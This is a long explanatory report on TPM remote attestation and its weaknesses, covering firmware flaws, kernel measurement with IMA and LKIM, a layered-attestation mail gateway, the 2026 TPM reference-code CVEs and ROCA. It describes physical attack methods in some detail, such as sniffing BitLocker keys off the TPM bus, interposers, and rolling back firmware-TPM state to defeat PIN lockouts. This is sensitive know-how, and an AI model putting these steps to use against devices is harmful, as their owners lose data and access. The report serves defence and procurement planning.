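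The case also shows how much code a verifier trusts when it trusts "the firmware". CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates responses to security flaws, explains that EDK II's network package contains a whole TCP/IP stack, the software that lets a computer communicate over the internet. Researchers had disclosed nine other flaws in the package in January 2024, and it has had no designated maintainer since mid-2023.

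The functions that take the measurements can themselves be vulnerable to attack. The firmware has to read a bootloader or a disk's partition table before measuring it, and an attacker may have written the data it reads. AlmaLinux's *alsa-2024:3017* (2024), a security update for that Linux distribution's copy of EDK II, fixes memory errors in the functions that measure bootloaders and partition tables.

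Some ways around Secure Boot leave the evidence intact, such as reinstalling an old bootloader that has a valid signature. CERT/CC's *Microsoft-signed UEFI shim bootloaders vulnerable to Secure Boot bypass* (June 2026) warned about old versions of shim, a small program signed by Microsoft that many Linux systems use to start. The firmware is sound in this attack, so the old shim's hash stays in PCR 4 whatever the attacker does next, and a verifier can reject the machine even before the machine receives Microsoft's update revoking those versions. An attacker can falsify only the measurements made after the takeover, so more of the record stays usable when the takeover happens later in the boot process.

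### What a file's hash leaves out

After startup, Linux's IMA can keep measuring files as programs use them. A policy selects which files to measure, for example by their owner or security label.

IMA can extend a file's hash into a PCR for a verifier to check later, or it can compare the hash with a required value and block the file if the two differ. An administrator can tighten the policy on a running machine but can't loosen it without a reboot. (In service, IMA also raises a good many false alarms, often because of ordinary software updates.)

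A matching hash shows that the right file was on the disk when the program started, but not what the program is doing now. Suppose a mail filter has a bug in the code that reads message headers. An attacker sends a message that exploits the bug and takes over the filter in memory. In one common technique, return-oriented programming, the attacker adds no new code but runs fragments of the program's own code in an unintended order. The file on disk doesn't change, so IMA's record still shows an approved mail filter.

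Interpreters have a similar problem. The Python interpreter has the same hash whether it runs a backup script or a password stealer, so the hash is informative only if the policy covers the scripts too. The same goes for a program whose behaviour depends on a configuration file.

IMA is also part of the kernel, so an attacker who controls the kernel can switch it off. Thomas and colleagues, from the University of Kansas, MITRE and the NSA, showed this in tests.

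### Measuring the kernel again while it runs

A server can't restart its kernel every few seconds, as it can its mail filter, so a tool has to inspect the kernel in memory. The Linux Kernel Integrity Measurer (LKIM), which dates back to at least 2007, was made for this, and WinKIM is its Windows counterpart.

Much of the kernel's memory changes all the time, so LKIM can't just hash it. Instead, it checks the loaded code and relationships that should hold in any uncompromised kernel. For example, the system call table lists the kernel function that handles each request from a program, and every entry should point to the kernel's own code. Malware that hides files often does so by redirecting one of these entries.

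LKIM is based on the idea that an attacker may get in through an unforeseen flaw but must make a lasting change to the kernel to stay in control. There are far fewer places to make such a change than there are ways to get in. Identifying those places took LKIM's developers a lot of skilled work, but anyone who attests a Linux kernel can reuse the result.

Current versions of LKIM get the data they check from the running kernel, so a rootkit (malware inside the kernel) could supply false data if its author had studied LKIM closely. Older versions avoided this by running in a separate virtual machine and reading the kernel's memory directly, but they depended on Xen, a system for running virtual machines that few people now use with Linux.

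### A mail gateway with layered attestation

Thomas and colleagues combined all these tools in one working system in March 2026. Layered attestation measures the boot, the kernel and the applications separately, in an order chosen so that a verifier has reason to believe each measurement before relying on the next.

Their example is a cross-domain system, a computer that passes email from a restricted network to a more open one. An intake program receives each message, a second rewrites its headers, a third decides whether it may leave, and a fourth sends it out. The security goal is that every message that reaches the open network has passed through all four stages, each running the approved program with the approved settings.

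The attacker in their model can log in as root, the Linux account with full privileges, and change files in many parts of the system. They can boot the machine into any state, read network traffic and send the gateway malicious messages. They can also take over the running kernel and restore it before anyone checks.

The team distilled its design into five maxims:

1. **Limit what can interact with what**, so that the properties being attested depend on a few parts that a verifier can measure. The gateway uses SELinux, a Linux module that can stop even root from touching particular files and programs. Only the intake program can use the restricted network, and each later program can read only from the one before it.
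2. **Measure long-lived programs again while they run, or keep programs short-lived.** The gateway starts a new set of processes for every message, so a malicious message may take over the process that handles it but can't affect the next message. Only the kernel needs measuring again.
3. **Don't let attestation depend on secrets that a brief break-in could expose.** An attacker who copies a secret keeps it after the break-in is over. The signing key therefore stays in the TPM.
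4. **Make every attestation show that it came from the genuine attestation software after a trustworthy boot.** The TPM will use the signing key only if PCRs 4, 7, 8, 9 and 11 hold the expected values. They cover the bootloader, the Secure Boot settings, the kernel and the policies for SELinux and IMA.
5. **Measure lower layers before the layers that depend on them, and avoid circular dependencies.**

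Suppose the gateway broke the fifth maxim by measuring its rewriting rules first and the kernel last. An attacker who already controlled the kernel could swap in an approved copy of the rules while the gateway measured them, then put the malicious copy back and repair the kernel before LKIM measured it. Both measurements would come out clean. If LKIM measures the kernel first, the attacker has to take over a healthy kernel between the two measurements, which is much harder than repairing one.

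Because the key is tied to the PCRs, the gateway needs a new signing key each time the owner changes the approved kernel or policies, and the old one has to be revoked or left to expire. The TPM can instead accept a separately signed statement of the new conditions. This is easier to manage but has to be handled carefully, because a statement meant for one key could be misused with another.

### What the tests found

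The team attacked its own prototype at several levels.

| What the team did | Result |
|---|---|
| Changed each measured part of the boot in turn | The TPM would not use the signing key |
| Loaded a ready-made malicious module into the kernel | The next LKIM check exposed it |
| Replaced the SELinux policy while the kernel was compromised | A separate measurement of the policy exposed the change |
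| Swapped the gateway's programs for malicious versions | Attestation detected the swaps, and IMA could also stop the programs from starting |
| Tried to replace the attestation programs | IMA prevented it |
| Disabled IMA from a compromised kernel | The attack worked, and an attacker could then have replaced LKIM with a dummy that always passes |

The team argued from the design that replayed or forged evidence would fail too, but did not try either attack.

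Attestation slowed the machine very little. The gateway handled 84,060 requests in ten minutes without it and 82,956 with an attestation every 15 seconds, a drop of 1.3%. At the same interval, building a Linux kernel on that machine took 2.3% longer, and creating processes took 4.3% longer. One attestation took 5.48 seconds on average, of which LKIM accounted for 5.05.

These figures come from one desktop computer with a four-core Intel processor and a software emulator in place of a TPM. A physical TPM may take longer to sign, but LKIM takes up so much of the time that the total might not change much. The 1.3% also covers only the machine's own work, not the work of writing the SELinux policy, redesigning an application around short-lived processes and renewing keys after updates. For most organisations, that work would surely be a bigger burden than the lost speed.

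The team also ran an automated search for every order in which an attacker could corrupt and repair components without getting caught. As the team expected, the search found attacks when the attacker could corrupt anything at any time. It found none once the team ruled out certain kinds of attack. The analysis also assumes that an uncorrupted measuring program always detects a corrupted target. For LKIM, the evidence for that assumption is a test with a known type of malware and an argument about how kernel malware has to behave.

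### The attacks the team had to exclude

The excluded attacks include altering the hardware or boot firmware, whether in the supply chain or afterwards, and waiting for an attestation to begin and then corrupting the system within the few seconds it takes. Both exclusions are fairly standard, and without the second, no order of measurement would help.

The third exclusion is more awkward because it covers attackers who have studied this particular design, whom the team calls attestation-attuned. They could exploit the circular relationship between LKIM and the kernel, in which IMA, a part of the kernel, makes sure that the machine runs the genuine LKIM, and LKIM then checks the kernel. They could also steal the secret that lets the TPM recognise a signing request from the proper program. The secret is a piece of data that no other program can read, and the team found no other practical way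 for the TPM to recognise these requests. Anyone who briefly controls the kernel can copy the secret and use it to have false evidence signed later, which breaks the third maxim.

Thomas and colleagues say that both compromises were necessary because of limits in current Linux, and they recommend a change for each. The first is to return to a version of LKIM that inspects the kernel from a separate virtual machine. The second is to let SELinux control access to the TPM's localities, which are labels that show where a command came from. The signing program would then not need a secret. Until these changes are made, the design is good at catching attackers who use general-purpose tools but weaker against those who prepare for it specifically. A gateway between a restricted network and an open one might well attract attackers who prepare.

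The design does little about the three firmware failures, each of which breaks one of its assumptions. The first exclusion rules out changes like the altered BIOS on the Dell laptop. The model also assumes that booting the gateway into a different state always changes the PCRs. On the Surface Pro 3, an attacker could boot another system and fill in the expected values, and so could have used a signing key tied to the empty bank. The team also reasons that malicious data isn't yet a threat during early boot because the code takes no outside input. This is fair for a machine that starts from its own disk, but CVE-2026-97631 was a flaw in how the firmware handled network messages during boot.

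The list of PCRs that control the signing key also omits PCR 0, where the firmware records its own measurement, so the key would remain usable even after an accurately recorded firmware change. Adding PCR 0 would at least let the owner exclude firmware with a known flaw, but the owner would have to renew the key after every firmware update.

As long as the boot was sound, the design does help a verifier detect tampering after startup, which TPM quotes could never do by themselves. A verifier that reads only boot measurements would have missed the malicious kernel module, and one that relied on IMA alone would probably have missed it too.

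The paper also sketches a version that the team hasn't built, in which the gateway would run in a virtual machine protected by AMD's SEV-SNP. SEV-SNP is a trusted execution environment (TEE), a processor feature that isolates code and data from the rest of the machine. The processor's own security firmware would record the virtual machine's initial contents and sign the record, so this version would depend much less on the computer's boot firmware. LKIM could read but not change the kernel's memory, and the kernel could not access LKIM's memory, which would remove the circular relationship.

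The owner would then have to trust AMD's security firmware instead of the computer manufacturer's. The same firmware problem may also occur inside the virtual machine, whose boot firmware is often EDK II. The copy of EDK II that AlmaLinux had to patch in 2024 was virtual machine firmware.

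## What can an attacker do with the machine in hand?

The attacks in the previous section don't require the attacker to open the computer, but a government can't assume that nobody will. People lose laptops, and some agencies keep servers in buildings that other organisations run.

How much a physical attack matters to a verifier depends on what the attacker gets from it.

| What the attacker gets | How | Effect on attestation |
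|---|---|---|
| A sealed secret, such as a disk key | Listening to the wires between the TPM and the processor | None directly; quotes stay accurate |
| A false PCR value | Altering the traffic on those wires, or resetting the TPM by itself | The TPM signs a false record with its real key |
| The TPM's private keys, or a certificate for a fake key | Breaking into the processor that runs a firmware TPM, or exploiting flaws in the TPM's code | The attacker can sign any record, without the TPM |
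| An old copy of the TPM's stored state | Rewriting the flash chip that holds a firmware TPM's state | None directly; the attacker gets unlimited guesses at a PIN |

### Listening for the disk key

When Windows Vista was still in development, Kursawe, Schellekens and Preneel of the Catholic University of Leuven described in *Analyzing trusted platform communication* how they tapped the wires between a discrete TPM and the processor. Their target was an IBM desktop with its TPM on a plug-in board, where the pins were far enough apart to attach probes easily. They recorded the traffic with a logic analyser, which captures digital signals, and could watch the boot firmware extending the PCRs.

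They had not yet extracted a key from the traffic, but they planned to try. A TPM is too slow to encrypt a whole disk, so it has to send the key to the processor.

With BitLocker, the TPM sends the processor a master key, which unlocks the key that encrypts the disk. In the default configuration the user doesn't type anything before Windows starts, so a thief can switch the laptop on and intercept the master key on its way to the processor.

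Pulse Security's *Extracting BitLocker keys from a TPM* (2019) demonstrated the attack on an HP laptop circuit board with a TPM 1.2 and on a Surface Pro 3 with a TPM 2.0. It required some soldering, and the Surface's already faulty screen broke in the process. Nurmi (2020) found an easier method. The flash chip that stores the boot firmware often shares wires with the TPM, and its pins are large enough for ordinary clips.

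*Understanding TPM Sniffing Attacks* (2021) describes how the Dolos Group, a team of security testers, went further with a client's "stolen" laptop. The laptop had Secure Boot, a firmware password and locked-down USB ports, but it started Windows without asking for a PIN. The testers extracted the disk key and ran an altered copy of the disk in a virtual machine, which automatically connected to the company's internal network through its VPN. In November 2024, the security consultancy NVISO extracted the disk key from the same Dell model that Nurmi had used, this time running Windows 11.

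All four had to open the computer.

| Demonstration | Equipment | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulse Security, 2019 | A programmable board for about NZ$40, plus soldering | No figure published | Disk key; full access to the Surface's files |
| Nurmi, 2020 | A commercial logic analyser, no soldering | Under a minute to record the signals, a few minutes in all | Disk key; ability to change files |
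| Dolos Group, 2021 | "Relatively cheap" hardware, no soldering | Under 30 minutes, including the network break-in | Disk key; access to the company's network |
| NVISO, 2024 | A logic analyser for about €300 | A few hours at most | Disk key; ability to change files |

These attacks leave the TPM's quotes accurate, but an attacker with the disk key can write to the disk as well as read it. Nurmi and NVISO both point out that this is enough to gain full control of Windows. Boot measurements don't cover most files on the Windows disk, so an attacker could presumably alter a few and return the laptop, and its next quote would look the same as the last one.

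### Why the key was readable

TPM 2.0 can encrypt its replies to the computer so that a probe on the wires picks up nothing useful. The computer encrypts a random value with a public key belonging to the TPM, and both sides derive a session key from that value. The TPM then encrypts its reply with the session key. Windows did not use this feature for BitLocker in 2019, and NVISO found that it still didn't in 2024.

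When Pulse Security reported the attack, Microsoft replied that it already knew about it. The attack worked on every discrete TPM, and BitLocker's default configuration did not try to stop it. In 2008, Microsoft had advised customers who worried about such attacks to add a check before startup. It also argued that an attacker who couldn't listen to the TPM could attack the computer's memory instead.

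Encrypted sessions would have stopped the cheapest version of the attack, the clip-on probe, but they would not have protected the key from a more determined attacker. *Understanding TPM Sniffing Attacks* explains that an attacker can remove the TPM from the board, send it the expected boot measurements and have it unseal the key. Anyone with a copy of the firmware can work out those measurements. Encryption doesn't help because the attacker is now at one end of the session, and the processor has nowhere to store a secret that would let the TPM distinguish it from an impostor.

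A startup PIN supplies a secret that the user remembers. The TPM won't unseal the disk-encryption key until someone enters the correct PIN, and it limits the number of wrong guesses. A thief who switches on the stolen laptop therefore has no key to intercept. If the disk-encryption software checked the PIN instead of the TPM, the thief could copy the disk and try guesses as fast as a computer can make them.

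Even when a PIN is required, the key crosses the wires unencrypted when the rightful user enters the PIN, so Nurmi warns that someone listening at that moment can capture the key. An employee who knows the PIN to a work laptop can also take the key this way, then edit the disk to become an administrator.

An attacker who can borrow the laptop and return it might also replace the startup software with a copy that records the PIN. As a defence, the TPM can produce a six-digit code that the user compares with the one shown in a phone app before typing the PIN. The TPM produces the right code only if the firmware is unmodified.

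A PIN also prevents a machine from restarting unattended, which is inconvenient for servers. For these, *Understanding TPM Sniffing Attacks* recommends remote attestation, in which a central server holds the disk key and sends it only after checking a quote. But an attacker who can feed the TPM the expected measurements can also get a quote that passes the check. Against that attacker, much of the benefit comes from the central server's ability to refuse a machine reported stolen or detect one that has been restarting unusually often.

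### Making the TPM sign a false record

Kursawe and colleagues in Leuven worried more about attackers who change the traffic than about those who listen to it. They described three ways to give the TPM a false picture of the computer, but had not yet tried them. An attacker could send the TPM a reset signal while the computer keeps running, cut the TPM off during startup so that it misses the real measurements, or alter the measurements on their way to it.

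In the toy example from the first section, the machine with the modified bootloader left the register at 11 instead of the healthy value, 03. Suppose the attacker resets only the TPM. The register goes back to 00, and the attacker's operating system sends 41, 17 and 68, which brings it to 03. Alternatively, an interposer, a small board wired between the two chips, could replace the modified bootloader's hash, 52, with 17, which also leaves the register at 03. Because the attacker controls the operating system, they can edit the event log to match.

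The quote passes the nonce and signature checks, as it did with the dishonest firmware in the previous section. Interposers and resets therefore threaten the quote's reliability, while a probe that only listens doesn't.

Both kinds of attack exist in practice. *Hello Again* (Werling, Prein and colleagues, 2026) cites work on resetting discrete TPMs that goes back to 2007, and Nurmi cites TPM Genie, an interposer by Jeremy Boone. The parts for an interposer are probably cheap. Werling's team built one for the flash chip's wires, rather than the TPM's, around a microcontroller that costs about $5. The flash chip's wires can run at up to 100 MHz, while the TPM standard specifies 10 to 24 MHz.

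A TPM can authenticate commands as well as encrypt data, which makes it harder for an interposer to change a measurement unnoticed. The firmware first has to confirm that it is communicating with the real TPM, for instance by checking the EK certificate at every boot. Kursawe and colleagues noted that a protected channel doesn't stop someone from resetting the TPM. Tamper switches on the case can alert the owner, but they aren't connected to the TPM, so it can't erase its keys when somebody opens the case.

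### Moving the TPM into the processor

A firmware TPM removes most of these opportunities. On many newer machines, its link to the rest of the processor stays inside the chip package, so an attacker has no easily accessible wires to tap and no separate chip to reset or remove. This gives a verifier better protection against false PCR values.

A firmware TPM usually runs on a small security coprocessor, which enforces the PIN and the PCR conditions. Someone who breaks into the coprocessor can therefore bypass both. In 2023, researchers including Werling demonstrated this on AMD processors with an attack they named faulTPM, which compromised the coprocessor and, through it, the TPM's secrets.

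Stealing an AK is worse for attestation than tampering with wires, because the attacker no longer has to keep a doctored machine running.

### The 2026 flaws in shared TPM code

On 11 August 2026, the CERT Coordination Center's *TCG TPM 2.0 reference code found vulnerable to information leakage* (2026) disclosed two flaws that can lead to forged attestations. Researchers at Intel had found them in the Trusted Computing Group's reference code, which TPM makers use as a starting point for their products.

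The flaws undermine the credential challenge, in which a TPM shows that it holds an AK by decrypting a secret with its EK. CVE-2026-6727 is a timing leak. The TPM's decryption time varies slightly with the message, and an attacker who measures the differences may be able to decrypt messages meant for the EK, including the challenge. An attacker who succeeds can ask the service to certify a key held in ordinary software, recover the secret without passing the TPM's check, and receive a genuine certificate for a fake AK. CVE-2026-6726 leaks information that also lets an attacker obtain a certificate for a fake key.

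AMD's *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) Reference Code Errata* confirms that both flaws affect its firmware TPMs and rates them 8.5 and 8.3 out of 10. The affected processors range from the Ryzen 3000 series to the Ryzen AI 400 series, along with some server and embedded chips. AMD gave fixes to computer manufacturers between May and August, but each manufacturer must include them in its own firmware updates. An earlier flaw in the same reference code, which AMD's *TPM Reference Implementation* lists as CVE-2025-2884, also affected AMD's firmware TPMs and could let an attacker read data stored in the TPM.

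Intel's products are affected too. The CERT Coordination Center contacted 37 organisations and by 12 August had a definite answer for only six. The other 31 included Infineon and Nuvoton, which make discrete TPMs, so the flaws may not be limited to firmware TPMs.

These attacks require privileged access to the TPM's command interface, so they aren't strictly hardware attacks. Someone holding the machine may get that access by booting their own operating system, but malware with administrator rights may also have it.

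### Winding back the count of wrong PINs

A four-digit PIN has 10,000 possible values, so it protects very little unless something limits the guesses. According to Microsoft's documentation, the TPM locks after 32 wrong guesses and then lowers its failure count by one every ten minutes, allowing one new guess. At that rate, trying all 10,000 takes about 100,000 minutes, or 69 days. The limit works only if the TPM keeps its count of failures.

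*Hello Again* shows how to make a firmware TPM lose stored information. Researchers from the Technical University of Berlin presented the paper in November 2026 at ACM CCS, a leading computer security conference, where it won a distinguished paper award. The attack mainly targets Windows Hello, the Windows sign-in system, which accepts PINs as short as four digits.

A discrete TPM stores its long-term state on its own chip. A firmware TPM has no such storage, so it keeps its state on the flash chip that holds the boot firmware. The processor encrypts this state with keys unique to the device and can detect any edits. An attacker can still copy the encrypted state and write the old copy back later, which returns the count of wrong guesses to its earlier value.

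Many newer PCs guard against this with counters in the flash chip that are supposed to only go up. When the TPM saves its state, the processor signals the chip to add one to the counter. The processor then rejects any old copy of the state because it no longer matches the counter. The Berlin team got past this defence in two ways.

On AMD processors, the firmware doesn't check that the counter went up. The team put an interposer between the processor and the flash chip. It blocked the increment command and reported success, so the old state still matched the counter.

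Flash chips from Winbond, which has over a quarter of the market, have a different weakness. A brief, well-timed drop in supply voltage makes the chip reveal the secret key it uses to sign its counter values. With the best settings, this takes about a second. An interposer with the key can then fake any counter value. Intel's firmware made the attack easier by setting up the same key at every boot, so an attacker needed to extract it only once.

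The team tested the AMD method on an HP OmniBook 3 with Windows Hello. Windows forced a restart after every five guesses, and the interposer restored the old state each time. At 4.14 guesses a minute, trying all 10,000 PINs would take 40 hours. For BitLocker, the team used a Framework Laptop 13 with an Intel processor and a Winbond chip. BitLocker's startup prompt adds no limit of its own, so each restart gave 32 guesses. At the resulting rate of 34.1 guesses a minute, trying a million six-digit PINs would take 20 days instead of 19 years.

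| PIN length | Longest time with the documented lockout | Windows Hello under attack | BitLocker under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 digits | 69 days | 40 hours | 5 hours, if an administrator allows PINs this short |
| 6 digits | 19 years | 168 days | 20 days |
| 8 digits | 1,903 years | 46 years | 6 years |

The team calculated the times under attack from the speeds it measured. In both tests it had set the PIN itself, close to where the search began, and found it after 236 guesses. That took 57 minutes for Windows Hello, excluding a stoppage to fix the script, and just under seven minutes for BitLocker. Finding a randomly chosen PIN would take half the longest time on average. The figure of 69 days without the attack assumes a ten-minute wait per guess. On three of the laptops the wait was two hours, which raises the figure to 833 days.

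The work takes more skill than clipping on a probe. The attacker has to remove the flash chip from the motherboard, wire in the interposer, and attach equipment that reads the screen and types PINs. The Hacker News' *New Attack Bypasses TPM Lockout to Crack Windows Hello and BitLocker PINs* (2026) says the researchers also changed firmware settings to slow down each laptop's link to its flash chip. The Hacker News found no reports of the attack outside the lab, but the team has published its designs and code, which makes the attack easier to repeat.

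Some machines can be attacked without the interposer. The team wrote old copies of the flash contents back to nine computers, and seven detected the change. The other two were AMD desktops whose flash chips had no counters. On those, a device for reading and writing flash chips was enough to reset the count. Intel machines without the counters still detected the change, apparently because Intel has an older defence of its own.

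### What the manufacturers did about it

In January 2025, Werling and colleagues first told Winbond that its chips were vulnerable to voltage drops. They reported the key leak in April 2026. Winbond is considering a change to the chip but has promised nothing. AMD heard about the unchecked counter in February 2026 and confirmed the flaw on 17 November. It plans to release firmware fixes between then and February 2027, according to TU Berlin's *Windows-Sicherheit* (2026). The researchers did not tell AMD about the desktops without counters until November.

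Intel attributes the problem to another company's flash chip. That is a fair account of the leak, but the researchers think Intel could protect these machines by going back to its older defence. Microsoft rated the Windows Hello report as moderate and below its threshold for an immediate fix, but it now recommends PINs of at least six digits.

The researchers advise adding at least two digits to existing PINs and using at least eight for new ones. This seems the most useful step for an agency to take now, because it doesn't depend on any manufacturer. Going from six digits to eight raises the maximum time needed to find a BitLocker PIN from 20 days to six years. A longer PIN doesn't repair the lockout, and a faster version of the attack would shorten these times.

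The attack in *Hello Again* defeats the PIN lockout but does not forge a quote. The PCRs reset at every boot, so restoring old stored state doesn't put false measurements into them, and the AK stays inside the TPM. The attacker can sign in as the user, on the user's own machine, with accurate boot measurements. A Windows Hello PIN can also unlock device-bound keys and an employer's single sign-on. A relying party that receives a healthy quote and a correct login has no sign of the attack.

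### When one machine is enough

The usual reply is that the attacker needs physical access to each machine. Nurmi accepts that unrestricted physical access typically lets an attacker defeat a machine's security, but adds that attackers have budgets, so the difficulty of the attack still matters.

Physical attacks are impractical at scale. A remote intruder can't clip a probe to a motherboard, and no intelligence service is going to open a hundred thousand office PCs. Bus sniffing and interposers therefore barely affect the results when an agency uses attestation to look for malware across its fleet.

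A TPM protects a computer much less once an attacker has the machine in hand. Lost laptops were the reason for the Defense Department's 2007 memo, yet an attacker with €300 of equipment can defeat the TPM's protection in an afternoon if the laptop has no startup PIN. Werling says in the TU Berlin announcement that Windows Hello and BitLocker were designed for exactly these situations.

How long the attacker can keep the machine also matters. A few minutes in a hotel room or at a border checkpoint could be enough to take a disk key from a laptop that doesn't require a PIN. An attacker can't spend twenty days guessing there, but can with equipment captured at a forward base. If the owner reports the loss, the network can lock the machine out, but the data on its disk may stay valuable for years.

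The most worrying case for attestation is tampering during delivery or repair. Someone who handles a machine at that stage could fit an interposer, and the agency would then put the machine on its network and accept its false quotes for as long as it stayed in service. The attacker needs only one such machine in the right office. Inspecting hardware on arrival and after repairs is a better defence against this than checking quotes more often.

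The reply fails if keys are stolen or fake. A single such attestation key (AK) can sign quotes for any number of impostors, and a verifier that accepts every certified TPM will admit them all. A verifier with its own list of machines would at least notice one identity appearing in several places. Exploiting the flaws that AMD and Intel had to fix in 2026 may not require physical possession of the machine.

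Sometimes the suspected attacker is the machine's owner, who has it in hand from the start. Kursawe and colleagues noted that in some uses, such as computing shared between organisations, the owner has an interest in lying about the machine. A government faces this problem when it wants evidence about a contractor's servers. If the contractor can open the racks in private, a valid quote from a discrete TPM can't rule out an interposer, so the government would also need some control over who has physical access to the hardware.

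## Who vouches for the keys, and what does managing them cost?

Control over who handles a machine has to start before the owner receives it, because the TPM's manufacturer usually creates the endorsement key (EK) in a factory the owner never sees. From then until the machine is scrapped, its quotes stay trustworthy only if several organisations do their jobs properly.

| Stage | Who has to act | What fails if they don't |
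|---|---|---|
| Making and certifying the EK | TPM manufacturer | A verifier can't tell a real TPM from a software imitation |
| Shipping | Computer manufacturer and resellers | The buyer can't compare the machine with the one that left the factory |
| Enrolling | Owner | Nobody can tie a quote to a known machine |
| Renewing | Owner, with firmware and operating system vendors | Healthy machines fail their checks, or sealed keys stay locked |
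| Revoking | Whoever issued the certificate, and every verifier | A stolen key keeps passing |
| Retiring | Owner | Someone who acquires the old machine may still pass as the agency |

Managing the keys is not hard for one machine, but for a department with hundreds of thousands of machines from several manufacturers, it is probably most of the cost of attestation. There appear to be no published figures.

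### From the factory to the buyer

The TPM manufacturer runs a certificate authority (CA), which signs a certificate for each EK. A CA normally keeps its root key offline and uses it to certify intermediate keys, which sign the individual certificates. A verifier follows the chain of signatures from the EK certificate to a root certificate it already trusts.

Someone has to collect the right certificates from every manufacturer whose TPMs are in the fleet. *Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices* (Diamond, Grayson and colleagues, 2022) advises owners to ask the manufacturer for the correct certificate chain, because a genuine machine can fail the check without it.

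The EK certificate doesn't tie the TPM to the computer around it, but the computer's manufacturer can issue a platform certificate that does. It contains the model, the serial number, a list of internal parts and a reference to the TPM's EK certificate. The platform certificate has no key of its own and depends on the EK to link it to the hardware.

A machine's parts may change before delivery, for instance if a reseller adds memory. The reseller should then issue a delta platform certificate, which records the change and refers back to the original certificate. Without this delta certificate, the legitimate change will look like tampering.

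### Testing machines on arrival

The NSA's *Procurement and Acceptance Testing Guide for Servers, Laptops, and Desktop Computers* (2023) recommends an automated test of every new machine to confirm that Secure Boot is on, that the TPM is enabled and activated, and that a valid platform certificate matches the parts inside. It advises buyers to write the test into their contracts, along with a requirement that resellers issue delta certificates, and to return as defective any machine that fails.

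The NSA suggests starting with pilots and testing a random sample of machines until the process is fully automatic. It also suggests running the tests on an isolated network, so that a compromised machine can't reach the rest of the organisation.

Buyers have to plan for TPMs and platform certificates when they order. In 2023, the TPM was typically an add-on for servers, and some manufacturers also sold platform certificates as an option. In 2024, the NSA noted that a buyer might need a special product code or a particular sales contact to get a platform certificate.

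The guide refers buyers to a demonstration that Diamond's team at NIST, the US standards agency, built with industry. Dell, HP Inc., Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), Intel and Seagate supplied hardware, including a Lenovo laptop from Intel. Archer, Eclypsium and IBM supplied software for inventory, firmware scanning and security monitoring. The NSA contributed HIRS, its open-source tool for checking certificates and machine integrity.

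To test a Dell or HP laptop, an administrator booted it over the network into a temporary Linux system. A program listed the laptop's parts and sent the list to HIRS, which checked the certificates and compared the parts. For Intel's machines, the administrator entered the serial number on Intel's website, downloaded the certificate and ran Intel's tool. Dell and HPE servers each had their own tool. Machines that passed went into an inventory. The system kept checking them while they were in use and could open an incident record when something changed.

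Repairs required more certificate work, and the procedure again depended on the brand. With HIRS, the owner issued a delta certificate after replacing a part. With Intel's system, the owner uploaded the new configuration and Intel's service regenerated the certificate. For a Dell server, a Dell technician created a new parts list and Dell signed it.

Dell's support page *如何验证安全组件验证(在设备上)证书* illustrates the manual work. To check a certificate with HIRS, the administrator mounts a hidden disk partition, copies out the certificate file and splits it in two. The administrator then collects more certificates from Dell and from the manufacturer of that model's TPM. HIRS can't locally check certificates from the cloud version of Dell's service.

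### What acceptance testing can't find

NIST's demonstration showed that the tools could work together but barely tested them against an attacker. Diamond and colleagues state that it was not a red-team exercise, in which testers try to defeat the system. They only simulated swapped parts, once by giving Intel's tool the data file for a different machine and once by changing a virtual machine's hardware. Both checks failed, as they should have.

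The project did not cover changes to the operating system, and it postponed comparing boot firmware with signed reference values. Some of the software was still a proof of concept.

A bigger limitation is that the test relies mostly on what parts report about themselves. A counterfeit network card could report the model and serial number of a genuine one. NCC Group's *Dell Technologies Secured Component Verification* (2021), a review of Dell's tool, found that many components lacked strong attestation. An interposer fitted during delivery would not have to report anything, so the machine would still pass.

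Seagate's hard drives used a better approach. Each drive had its own key and certificate, and signed a challenge to show it was genuine. It then signed hashes of its firmware, which the team compared with values it had received in advance. The NSA expects a protocol called SPDM to bring similar checks to memory, network cards and other parts.

### Enrolling the machine

Once a machine has passed, the owner has to give it an attestation key (AK) and a certificate for that key, usually through the credential challenge. For a fleet, the owner has to run a CA, protect its signing key and record which EK belongs to which machine. If the CA accepts any TPM with a valid EK certificate, an attacker can buy an ordinary laptop and enrol it.

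The endorsement key (EK) alone is enough for a simple inventory, and one Windows command displays its hash. But anyone who has seen the hash can repeat it. For more demanding uses, the NSA favours a key created by the owner, because the machine can use it to answer a challenge.

A manufacturer can save the owner some of this work by installing an initial device identity (IDevID), the kind of factory-made key that Fedorkow and colleagues require in network equipment. The NSA wrote in 2024 that TPMs did not ship with identity keys, but HPE had already added one to its server in NIST's demonstration. STMicroelectronics now offers a TPM, the ST33KTPM-IDevID, with an identity and attestation credentials. A network can use such an identity to recognise a new machine when it first starts and set it up automatically.

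The owner has to enrol a machine again after a repair that replaces its TPM, because the new TPM has a different EK. Replacing a motherboard usually replaces a discrete TPM, and replacing a processor can replace a firmware TPM. The owner also has to recover any disk key that the old TPM had sealed.

### ROCA: certified chips with weak keys

In 2017, many organisations had to replace weak keys that their TPMs had generated. Nemec, Sys and colleagues reported in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* (2017) that, for some RSA keys generated by Infineon chips, an attacker could work out the private key from the public key alone. The flaw became known as ROCA.

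An RSA public key contains the product of two large secret primes, and the key is secure only if nobody can find them. Infineon's software didn't choose its primes freely. Each one had the form

`p = k × M + (65537^a mod M)`

where M is a fixed product of small primes and only k and a vary. In a 2,048-bit RSA key, each prime is 1,024 bits long and M is 971 bits long, so k has only about 53 bits. An attacker can guess part of the information about a and use an algebraic method, devised by Don Coppersmith, to find the rest of the prime.

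The researchers estimated that breaking a 2,048-bit key would cost at most $20,000 to $40,000 in rented computing, and that breaking a 1,024-bit key would cost $40 to $80. The 2,048-bit cost is too high for attacking every laptop in a department, but a foreign intelligence service could easily afford it to get one useful attestation key.

The same pattern made the keys easy to recognise. Both primes leave a power of 65537 as the remainder after division by M, so their product does too. Both owners and attackers could test public keys for this in moments.

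The flaw dated back to at least 2012 and affected chips certified under both FIPS 140-2, the US standard for cryptographic modules, and Common Criteria, an international scheme. The researchers confirmed about 760,000 vulnerable keys of all kinds and thought the true number could be 100 to 1,000 times higher. The best figure for TPMs alone is rough. Maciu's *Crypto Agility by Design*, a slide deck from a cryptography vendor, refers to millions of chips.

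Infineon corrected the firmware, and computer manufacturers distributed it in their own updates. But the corrected firmware only changed how the TPM made new keys, so owners still had to replace their existing weak keys, get certificates for the new ones, revoke the old certificates and seal disk keys again. Microsoft published separate instructions for BitLocker, Windows Hello, virtual smart cards and its attestation service, among others.

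A verifier couldn't safely skip this by checking that the TPM had new firmware. A quote includes the firmware version, but an attacker who has broken the AK can sign a quote containing any version number.

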